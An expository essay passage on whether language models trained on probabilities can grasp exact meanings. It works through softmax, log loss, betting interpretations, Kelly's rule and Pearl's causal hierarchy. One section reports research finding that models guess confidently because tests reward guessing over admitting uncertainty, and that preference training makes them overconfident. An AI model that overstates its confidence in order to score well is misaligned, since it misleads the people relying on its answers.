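# Whether systems trained on probabilities can grasp exact meanings

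## The argument and the notions it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to estimate how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. They write by making one such estimate after another. A common objection is that some of the things people mean by their words are exact, and a system that only weighs likelihoods could never grasp them. The usual example is the number two. "Two" does not mean "roughly two" or "probably two", and nobody expects one plus one to have a different answer tomorrow.

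The objection applies to any trained model. Such a system gets its numerical settings, called parameters, by fitting data, unlike an ordinary program, whose rules are written by a programmer. Language models are the natural test case because they produce the words in question.

### The four steps

Laid out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A trained model does nothing but assign probabilities that it learned from data.
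2. Some meanings, that of "two" above all, are exact and certain.
3. What is only probable cannot amount to what is exact.
4. So a trained model does not grasp those meanings.

This argument is a reconstruction, since people who raise the objection usually press one part of it and take the rest for granted. The computer scientist Walid Saba comes closest to making the whole argument. In The Gradient's *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021), he argued that a listener must recover the "one and only one thought" behind a sentence. He later added in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that learning an absolutely true fact from data would take infinitely many examples. The best-known slogan for premise 1 comes from Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. He described the achievements of deep learning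 as "just curve fitting" in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), though his own complaint concerned cause and effect.

Milder versions of premise 1 are common. Valerie Nirala of the American Statistical Association ends *AI Doesn’t Think. It Predicts* (2026), a Stattr@k piece for students and new statisticians, with "Not certainty, just likelihood." The much-cited *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes the models as generative mathematical models, very unlike a child who learns language among people with whom it shares a world.

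Two related arguments reach a similar conclusion without appealing to probability. Schaengold (2024), in *Computers Can’t Do Math*, follows the philosopher Saul Kripke and holds that computers only simulate addition, an objection that would apply to a pocket calculator as much as to a chatbot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If either argument works, the conclusion in step 4 could be true even though steps 1 to 3 do not establish it.

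The argument depends heavily on the words "nothing but" in premise 1. If a model carries out an addition in the course of assigning probabilities, premise 3 does not apply to the addition. So it matters what happens between the model's input and its output.

### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the phrase "one plus one equals" into tokens, the units that the model works with. Tokens can be whole words or fragments. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of "Leiden", which one common scheme splits into "Lei" and "den", though it leaves "beautiful" and "summer" whole. The words in "one plus one equals" are so common that the phrase normally becomes four tokens. The same sum in figures, "1 + 1 =", becomes a different sequence, and nothing at this stage marks the two as equivalent.

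The network then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from the earlier tokens into every vector, so by the last layer the vector at "equals" also depends on "one", "plus" and "one".

A bigram model, an older kind of language model, counts how often one word followed another in its training text and divides by how often the first word occurred. After "equals" it gives the same probabilities for the next word whether the sum was one plus one or three plus four. Looking further back helps, but the table of counts soon becomes impossibly large. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, cites a figure of potentially 10⁵⁰ free parameters for ten-word sequences drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. A neural network replaces the table with a function, which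 also gives probabilities for sequences that never occurred in the training text.

At the end, the network produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the results add up to 1.

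Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, and the scores after "one plus one equals" were 6 for "two", 2 for "three", 1 for "one" and 0 for "eleven". The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 414.5, so the probability of "two" is 403.4 / 414.5, or 0.973.

Critics can correctly point out that softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1 (rounding in the hardware aside), because the exponential of a finite number is never zero. A wrong token such as "three" keeps a small probability however long training goes on.

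### How the scores come about

Before training, the parameters are random numbers and the four tokens would have roughly equal probabilities, about 0.25 each. If the training text contains the sentence "one plus one equals two", the training program computes a penalty from the probability that the model gave to "two". This penalty, the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. At 0.25 the penalty is 1.39. With the later scores, which give "two" a probability of 0.973, it is 0.027. If the text continued with "three" instead, the penalty with those same scores would be 4.03, because the log loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

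The program then works out, for every parameter, which way a small change would lower the penalty, and makes that change. If the scores were adjusted directly, the score of the token that came next would rise in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and every other score would fall in proportion to its own probability. With each probability starting at 0.25, the score for "two" would rise by 0.75 and each of the others would fall by 0.25. This step would raise the probability of "two" from 0.25 to about 0.48. Real training uses much smaller steps and changes the parameters that produce the scores. Those parameters are also used for every other sentence, so a change that improves the prediction for this sum can make others worse, and training favours settings that do well across the whole body of text. van Duijn and colleagues put that body at up to trillions of tokens and the number of parameters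 at anything from millions to more than a trillion.

The penalty depends only on which token came next, not on the number two or on whether one plus one really is two. A training text full of jokes in which one plus one equals eleven would push the model towards "eleven". That part of premise 1 correctly describes this stage of training.

### How the model writes

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. With the scores above, about 27 in 1,000 draws would give a token other than "two".

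How often this happens also depends on a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. For the same four scores the probabilities come out as follows:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.9996 | 0.973 | 0.789 |
| three | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.107 |
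| one | under 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.065 |
| eleven | under 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. By convention, at a temperature of zero the program picks that token instead of sampling at random, so it writes "two" every time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the trained parameters, so some of the randomness that people notice in chatbots comes from a setting that someone chooses after training.

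### What later training changes

A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token, continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as highly capable but hardly useful. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example questions with good answers, which is still next-token prediction, but on a smaller and better-chosen text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal raises the probability of the good ones. For tone or harmlessness, the reward usually comes from a second model trained on human preferences. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from a program that checks the answer.

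In rough outline, a model trained on one plus one with this last method samples several answers, rather than being given the next token from existing text. A checker compares each answer with the correct result and returns +1 or −1. The update then makes the tokens in the successful answers more probable and those in the failures less probable. After enough of this training, the 0.973 on "two" partly reflects which answers were rewarded, and is no longer just an estimate of how documents tend to continue.

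Millière and Buckner give this as one of two reasons to reject the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens", which they call the redescription fallacy. Their other reason, which applies even to a base model, is that a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may have learned a way to solve sums because sums occur in text. Premise 1 therefore does not follow from the training method, but only looking inside trained networks can settle whether it is false.

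Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the later stages of training matter. Schüle holds that adjusting a model to human feedback mostly controls its output and leaves its core semantic capabilities largely unchanged, and he points to early GPT models that showed similar abilities before developers used such methods. But his remark concerns feedback on behaviour, which differs from training with a checker that rewards correct sums. Van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from the first stage.

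### Concept, content and reference

Premises 2 and 4 speak of meanings and of grasping them, and philosophers have more exact words for what is at stake.

The content of a thought or sentence is what it means, which determines what would make it true. "There are two cups on the table" means that there are exactly two, so a third cup would make it false. A concept is a part of a content that can also occur in other contents. Someone with the concept of two can think that there are two cups, that two is even, and that two comes before three. Reference is the relation between a word or phrase and the thing it stands for, as "the evening star" stands for Venus.

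Two expressions can refer to the same thing but express different concepts, as the logician Gottlob Frege pointed out. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to Venus, but people had to discover this. Frege said that such expressions differ in sense. Similarly, "one plus one" and "the only even prime number" refer to the same number, but a child may understand the first expression years before the second. Saba relies on this distinction in The Gradient, where he claims that neural networks deal only with the values of expressions and miss the rest of what the expressions convey.

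Numbers also pose a problem for the idea of reference itself. Schüle notes in his account of Frege that it seems clear enough what a name refers to until one considers names like "the number 2". One can point at Venus or a pair of cups, but not at the number 2.

A state that has content can be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose brain enters a certain state when a fly passes, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state is about whatever triggers it, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, one needs a reason to count only flies as what the state is about. The same requirement applies to a language model. If it produces "two" after "one plus two equals", a reader can see that the answer is wrong. It is harder to say whether anything inside the model had content that was wrong, and theories of content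 disagree about what would make that true.

To grasp a concept is, at the least, to be capable of thoughts whose content includes it. What more it takes is in dispute.

### Four meanings of "certain"

The word "certain" in premise 2 can mean at least four things:

- Determinate content: there is a settled answer, in every case, to what the word or thought applies to.
- Necessary truth: the statement could not have been false, as with 1 + 1 = 2.
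- Credence of 1: someone believes the statement to the highest degree, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Sharp boundary: the concept has no borderline cases, unlike "tall" or "bald".

These four properties are easy to confuse because "two" and simple sums involving it seem to have all of them, but they can occur separately. A gambler may have a credence of 1 that a horse will win, and the horse may still lose. The frog's case shows that sharp boundaries don't guarantee determinate content, because even if "fly" and "fly or bee" were both perfectly sharp, it could remain unsettled which of them the frog's state was about.

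The argument works only if "exact and certain" has the same sense throughout. The 0.973 in the worked example is the probability that a particular token comes next. If it resembles anything on the list, it resembles a credence below 1. Concluding from this that the token's meaning is blurred or unsettled would require a further argument.

"Prediction as betting" and "Machine learning as curve fitting" cover premise 1, and "In what sense the concept 'two' is certain" covers premise 2. Four sections cover premise 3. "Whether an exact concept can be learned from examples" describes the gap between finite data and an exact rule, and "What makes 'plus' mean addition" discusses what could close that gap for a person or a machine. "What trained networks do when they add" gives the experimental evidence on premises 1 and 3, and "The argument that exact thought cannot be physical" covers a stronger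 form of premise 3 that would apply to brains as well. "Whether words in a model's output refer" and "Whether models understand" directly address the conclusion, step 4, and "What the arguments and evidence support" then summarizes the results.

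## Prediction as betting

Critics who say that a language model only places bets are describing something close to the mathematics of its training. Long before chatbots, researchers measured how predictable English is by having people guess a text letter by letter, and later by having them bet on each letter. The log loss now used to train language models is closely tied to how much such a bettor would win.

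### Guessing a text

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the guessing experiment in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked a subject to guess an unseen passage one symbol at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space, and gave the correct symbol after each wrong guess. In one passage the subject guessed 89 of 129 symbols correctly, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. In another version the subject kept guessing each symbol until he got it right. Of 102 symbols, he got 79 on the first attempt and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five attempts.

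The list of how many guesses each symbol took contains the same information as the text, because a perfect copy of the subject could use it to make the same guesses in the same order and recover the text. Shannon used such lists to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient code would need. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.75 bits per letter. Using the guesses of a subject who could see the preceding 100 letters, Shannon estimated it to be between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

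The subject's only task was to predict the next symbol, and he did it using his knowledge of English words, idioms and grammar. Saying that he only predicted symbols would be the redescription fallacy again.

### From guesses to stakes

A guess does not show how confident the guesser is. Someone who is nearly sure of the next letter and someone who slightly prefers it will both name it first. The size of a bet shows more about confidence, provided that the bettor has a reason to stake an amount that reflects it.

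Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much to bet. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning bet doubles the stake. If the wire is always accurate, the gambler should bet everything each time.

Now suppose the wire is right nine times in ten. Staking everything on each report still gives the highest average winnings, but a single false report ruins the gambler, and he has about a 12% chance of having any money left after twenty games. Kelly proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of his capital instead. With this wire, the best policy is to put 90% of the money on the reported winner and 10% on the other team. A correct report then multiplies his capital by 1.8 and a false one by 0.2, and over many games it grows by about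 44% per game.

The general rule is to divide the capital among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler can ignore the posted odds. Kelly also proved that, at fair odds, the highest possible growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Shannon defined it.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, put the two ideas together. They had subjects bet on each successive symbol of a text at odds of 27 for 1, which means that a stake on the correct symbol comes back 27-fold and the other stakes are lost. A bettor who spreads the money evenly over the 27 symbols always ends up where he started. One who predicts well gets richer, and the speed at which he does so gives an estimate of the entropy:

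entropy estimate = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

Here Sₙ is the bettor's wealth after n symbols, starting from 1. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report a gambling estimate of 1.25 bits per character. Tune's lecture notes *Information Theory* (2013) give 1.34 for *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography that Shannon had also used. Both estimates are close to the top of Shannon's range. At 1.34 bits, the bettor's wealth grows about 10.7-fold with every letter, and he gives the correct letter an average probability of about 0.4 (a geometric average, since the factors multiply).

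### Log loss and winnings

The same calculation works for a language model. Suppose a bookmaker pays 4 for 1 on each of the four possible continuations of "one plus one equals". A bettor puts 0.97 of the money on "two" and 0.01 on each of the other three tokens. If the text continues with "two", the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 4 × 0.97, or 3.88. If it continues with anything else, the wealth is multiplied by 4 × 0.01, or 0.04, a loss of 96%. Three correct predictions in a row more than make up for one miss.

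Over a longer text, these factors multiply. If the bettor starts with 1 and gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

wealth = 4ⁿ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(wealth) = n ln 4 − (total log loss)

The term n ln 4 is the same for every bettor, so whoever has the lowest total log loss ends up with the most money. For a real model, the size of its vocabulary replaces the 4. Training on log loss pushes the parameters towards values that would have maximized winnings from bets on the training text. To that extent, the critics' description is literally correct.

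It also follows that overconfidence costs money. Suppose that texts containing the phrase continue with "two" 97% of the time, and the other tokens share the rest equally. Staking 97% of wealth on "two" then multiplies wealth by 3.38 per bet in the long run. The factor falls to 3.26 with a stake of 90% and to 3.34 with a stake of 99%, while a bettor who stakes everything on "two" eventually loses it all. The best stake is the actual frequency, which is why a model trained this way produces usable probabilities and not just a ranking of tokens.

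### Belief as willingness to bet

Philosophers have used betting to explain what it means to believe something to a degree. The statistician David Spiegelhalter tells the history in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, showed that the laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles, given how much the person values each outcome. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar view, defining someone's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.

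On this view, following the laws of probability protects a bettor from certain loss. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, spends $1.20 to collect $1 whatever the weather. To avoid this, the bettor needs the two prices to add up to a dollar. The probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens meet this condition because softmax makes them sum to 1.

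De Finetti began his *Theory of Probability* with the claim that probability does not exist, meaning that it belongs to the person judging and not to the event. Spiegelhalter illustrates this with a coin that he has already tossed, looked at and covered up. Most people still say that the chance of heads is 50–50, which shows that people can assign a probability of 0.5 to an outcome that is already settled.

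Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, apply the idea to machines by treating the probability a machine computes as its subjective probability. They add that a machine that arrives at the true probability by luck has not learned it, just as nobody can learn the time from a broken clock that happens to be right.

### Where the comparison fails

Ramsey's account starts from preferences, so it requires a bettor who cares about winning or losing. A language model has no such stake, because the log loss is only a number in the training program. Ramsey's argument alone therefore doesn't establish that the model's probabilities are credences, though it may still be convenient to call them that.

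After training, the network is also a fixed function. The same sequence of tokens produces the same probabilities each time, apart from small variations in the hardware, and the network carries no winnings from one prediction to the next. In this respect it resembles a mortality table, which supplies the numbers an insurance company uses to bet on how long its customers will live.

The model bets on the next token, not on the sum. In a transcript of a pupil's wrong answers, a good predictor should therefore bet on "three", and doing so would not show any doubt about arithmetic. Höltgen and Williamson, in *Machine Learning Without True Probabilities*, reject the usual picture in which data are samples from a true distribution, and argue that people construct probabilities through their modelling choices. The 0.973 on "two" depends on which texts the developer collected, and is not an estimate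 of some hidden quantity attached to the sum.

Reinforcement learning weakens the comparison further, because it changes what the probabilities estimate. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Log loss encourages calibration, since a systematically overconfident or underconfident model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

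Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and a checker rewards only correct answers. A model that gives A and B in those proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). One that always gives A is right 70% of the time, so the reward pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is wrong 30% of the time. Kelly described an equivalent case in gambling. If a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, he should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return.

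Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and models trained on their ratings come to overestimate how often they are right.

### Probabilities that never reach 1

Softmax always leaves some probability for the wrong tokens, and log loss also discourages extreme probabilities. If the next token had been given a probability of 0, the penalty would be infinite, just as a bettor who stakes nothing on the winning outcome loses everything.

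If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "two" scores 30 points higher than each of the others, all the wrong tokens together have a probability of about 1 in 100 million. A chance of error doesn't by itself rule out a grasp of exact meanings. People make slips in sums that they understand perfectly well, and even a pocket calculator can err when stray radiation flips a bit in its memory.

A probability below 1 at the output is also weak evidence about the calculation that produced it. An ordinary program could add two numbers by the method children learn at school, then, instead of printing the answer, give the correct token and three wrong ones the same scores as in the earlier example and pass them through softmax. For one plus one, the program would also put 0.973 on "two", although its addition was exact. Someone who saw only the probabilities could not tell it from a program that had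 counted how often people write "two" after that phrase. Errors that depend on how common the correct answer is would be stronger evidence, and "What trained networks do when they add" covers them.

### Why models guess

Many people think of language models as gamblers because the models confidently state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

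Kalai and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The part about base models is a mathematical result about fitting a distribution of text. One person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. The proportion of facts that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the training text contains no errors.

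Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the way developers test models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a guess might earn a point, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. The paper examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

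Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question the confidence threshold, t, that a model must meet before it answers. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one gains 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right then gains half a point on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), while one that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average and does better to abstain.

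The argument about tests is a convincing account of incentives, but it does not experimentally isolate their effect on a trained model. Guessing also does not explain every false answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can repeat common human misconceptions, and that a confident response may be wrong.

The contrast between birthdays and patterns matters more for the argument about exact meanings. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to a poor model of the task, since the question contained the information needed. Sums are like letter counting because a single rule covers every case. The proof that a base model must sometimes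 get birthdays wrong is therefore no reason to expect it to get sums wrong.

They also deny that the trouble comes from producing one word at a time, since human speakers do too. They note that it's easy to build a system that never hallucinates, such as one that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions with answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

### The probability of a sentence

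The linguist Noam Chomsky objected to probabilistic accounts of language long before neural networks were good at language. In the late 1960s, criticising the philosopher W. V. Quine, he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless". He argued that the probability of his saying a particular English sentence could not be distinguished empirically from that of his saying a particular Japanese one.

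Such probabilities are tiny. At 1.3 bits per letter, a typical sentence of 100 letters has a probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁹, which is too small to measure by counting how often people say it. But the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large, and a model can compute it.

Chomsky's best-known example, from 1957, compares "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colourless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. He assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, and concluded that any statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds.

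Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that this follows only if a model gives a probability of zero to everything it has not seen. Simple counting does that, but statisticians already had methods that reserve some probability for unseen events. Pereira trained a small model on newspaper text in which each word leads to the next by way of 16 hidden classes. The probability that word y follows word x is

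p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x)

where the sum runs over the classes c. Nobody tells the model what the classes are, and it can group words that behave alike. If "green" often precedes the same kinds of words as other adjectives do, the pair "green ideas" gets a reasonable probability even if it never occurred. The classes also save a great many parameters. With 10,000 words, a full table of pairs needs 100 million entries, while this model needs about 320,000. It made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

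This result refutes Chomsky's argument for these two sentences, as Sprouse and colleagues concede in a later defense of his broader position. Their own count, based on three-word sequences, makes the reversed sentence only about 38 times less probable. The gap between 38 and 200,000 is a reason not to read such a ratio as a measure of grammaticality. *Probabilistic Syntax* (Manning, 2003) reports another reason, Chomsky's objection that "New York" is more frequent in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons that have nothing to do with language.

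Chomsky also objected to the mechanism. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig summarises the objection as saying that people start from something they mean and don't choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the previous two in a table of probabilities. This objection is stronger than the one about sentence probabilities, and Pereira's figure doesn't refute it. But it concerns how a system arrives at its words, and a system that started from a meaning would also produce some words more often than others.

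### Four places for probability

Probability can enter an account of a mind or a machine in at least four places. People who argue that systems trained on probabilities cannot grasp exact meanings tend not to distinguish between them.

Betting can be part of learning. Pereira describes a learner who spreads bets across several grammars and adjusts the bets as evidence comes in. The learner is more or less confident in each grammar, but each grammar can still be a set of exact rules.

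Probability can describe how strongly a person believes something. Someone who hears a carton rattle may have a credence of 0.6 that it holds exactly two eggs. With a credence of 0.9, the person would be surer of the same thing, but its meaning would be no more exact.

Output is a third place where chance can cause errors, but these errors don't make the underlying thought or calculation inexact. For example, a person who knows there are two eggs may say "three" by a slip of the tongue, and a calculator with a faulty display may show the wrong digit 27 times in 1,000.

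Finally, the content of a state could itself be probabilistic or otherwise inexact. The state might mean only "about two", so that three eggs would make it partly true, or its meaning might not settle whether three eggs would make it false. A system whose only number concepts were like this would lack the concept of two.

Premise 3, that something merely probable cannot amount to something exact, is false of learning, belief and output, as the examples of the grammars, the eggs and the faulty calculator show. It is plausible only for content. Log loss, softmax and random sampling involve at most learning, belief and output, so a critic who starts from them still has to show that the content is inexact.

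## Machine learning as curve fitting

Another common version of Premise 1 is that a trained model only fits a curve. Fitting a curve means choosing the settings of a formula so that its output comes close to some data, which scientists did by hand long before computers. Training a neural network is the same kind of procedure, with a far more flexible formula and log loss as the measure of closeness.

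### Many curves through the same points

A program might be given four measurements in which the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 gave the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. To fit a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, it could start with a = 0.5 and b = 0. Its predictions are then 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the squared errors add up to 3.5. The program adjusts a and b to lower this total, which reaches zero at a = 1 and b = 0, so the fitted curve is f(x) = x.

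The curve f(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also has an error of zero, because at each of the four inputs one of the factors in the extra term is zero. But at x = 4 the extra term is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so this curve gives 28 where the line gives 4. Multiplying the extra term by any constant c produces a curve that still fits perfectly. Its value at x = 4 is 4 + 24c, which can be any number.

A fifth measurement at x = 4 would leave only one member of this family, but multiplying the extra term by (x − 4) would give a new family that fits all five points. Finite data are consistent with more than one rule, a problem called underdetermination. "What makes 'plus' mean addition" discusses the same problem for sums, using Kripke's quus.

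The curve a program finds depends on more than the data. A program that can draw only straight lines will find f(x) = x from any two of the points. One that can draw any polynomial needs a further preference, such as a penalty for bends. Researchers call these built-in restrictions and preferences the learner's inductive bias. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its design and training procedure, and is much harder to state than "only straight lines".

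*AI World Models*, a set of notes on a talk by Keyon Vafa, describes a more realistic case. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in sequences representing taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave the pick-up point, the drop-off point and directions such as "SW" and "NE". When the network generated new rides, more than 99.9% of its turns were legal, and it found a valid route between new pairs of points 98% of the time.

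The rule behind the data is exact in this case. It is a finite list of intersections, the legal turns at each one, and where each turn leads. But a map that was wrong only in rarely used places could score about as well as the real one. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the network's routes and found that it contained streets that do not exist.

### Pearl's three levels

More data would narrow the choice between curves, but Judea Pearl's complaint concerns questions that no amount of observational data can settle. He told Quanta Magazine that he was very impressed by how many problems pure curve fitting could solve. His objection was that it does not show which way causation runs. An equation linking a barometer reading to the weather can be solved for either one, even though pushing the needle down does not cause a storm.

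Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. In an interview with Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, he explained them with the example of smoking:

- Association: how long do heavy smokers tend to live? Someone can answer this by watching people who smoke and people who don't.
- Intervention: how long would a person live if someone made them smoke five packs a day? This asks about the result of an action, and an experiment can answer it.
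- Counterfactual: a man of 80 has smoked five packs a day and is still alert. Would he be as alert if he had never smoked? The answer has to allow for what his survival reveals about his constitution.

In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where someone observes x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x.

A small example shows how far these can come apart. A machine has a light, X, and a buzzer, Y. Over a long period both are on 30% of the time and both are off the rest of the time. One possible wiring has the light switch on the buzzer, so that Y copies X. In another, a hidden timer switches on both. Someone who only watches the machine sees the same thing either way. But suppose that person now turns on the light by hand:

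| Probability that the buzzer is on | Light drives buzzer | Timer drives both |
|---|---|---|
| at a random moment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| when an observer sees that the light is on | 1 | 1 |
| when someone turns on the light by hand | 1 | 0.3 |

The curve that best fits the observations gives the first two rows but does not determine the third. Even a trillion more observations would not settle the third row, but trying the switch a few times almost certainly would.

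Experiments can also leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial recover, both among those who took the drug and among those who didn't. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. The trial results would be the same in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

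*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, popularised the ladder. According to an encyclopedia article on the book, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to giving counterfactuals their own level. However counterfactuals are classified, the patient's case depends on information that the trial doesn't supply.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that these examples are typical. Their theorem is about structural causal models, in which a function for each variable computes its value from other variables and random background factors. The functions and the probabilities of the background factors together determine the answers at all three levels.

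For some models, the answers at one level might settle all the answers at the next, meaning that any other model that agreed on the lower level would have to agree on the higher one. Bareinboim and his co-authors say that the hierarchy collapses in such a model. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. A model picked at random therefore has probability 0 of being one of them, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has probability 0 of being exactly one half.

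Data from one level therefore almost never settle every question at the next level by themselves. The theorem doesn't rule out settling some particular questions with those data, or adding assumptions. Pearl put the result informally in the interview with Peterman, saying that a question at one level requires assumptions of that level or higher.

Hospital records show how much a single assumption can do. Suppose half the patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, and that they recover at these rates:

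| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |

Doctors gave the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, so most of the patients who took it were severe cases. Of all the patients who took the drug, 58% recovered, compared with 72% of those who didn't. The drug looks harmful overall, although recovery was 10 points higher with it among both severe and mild cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

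If severity came before the treatment, and was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the recovery, the right calculation gives each group its share in the whole population:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Without the drug, the same calculation gives 0.60, so the drug helps. But suppose that the hospital assigned the drug at random and recorded severity afterwards, and that the drug turned mild cases into severe ones. Then 58% against 72% is the right comparison, and the drug does harm, even though the numbers in the records are the same.

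A neural network could estimate every percentage in this example, but choosing how to combine them requires a causal assumption. Pearl recommends dividing the work this way. In *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, an interview published by causaLens, which sells causal software, he says that deep learning can approximate the functions that causal formulas require.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, calls it a paradox that Pearl denies that statistics can capture causes yet shows how to build a causal model out of a standard statistical one. The statistician Ying Nian Wu made a related point in a 2020 exchange with Pearl, writing that all models make predictions and that a causal model just predicts what will happen under conditions different from those in which the data arose.

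Wu is right that P(y | do(x)) is a prediction. But the record of the light and the buzzer supports two different predictions, and a learner that has only this record has no basis for choosing between them. The mathematics may be ordinary statistics, but the choice requires information about the wiring, which the record lacks.

### What text contains

At the start of 2023, Pearl still held in *Causal Inference (CI)* (2023) that data fitting could never acquire causal reasoning. By September he had revised part of this view. He said in an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information.

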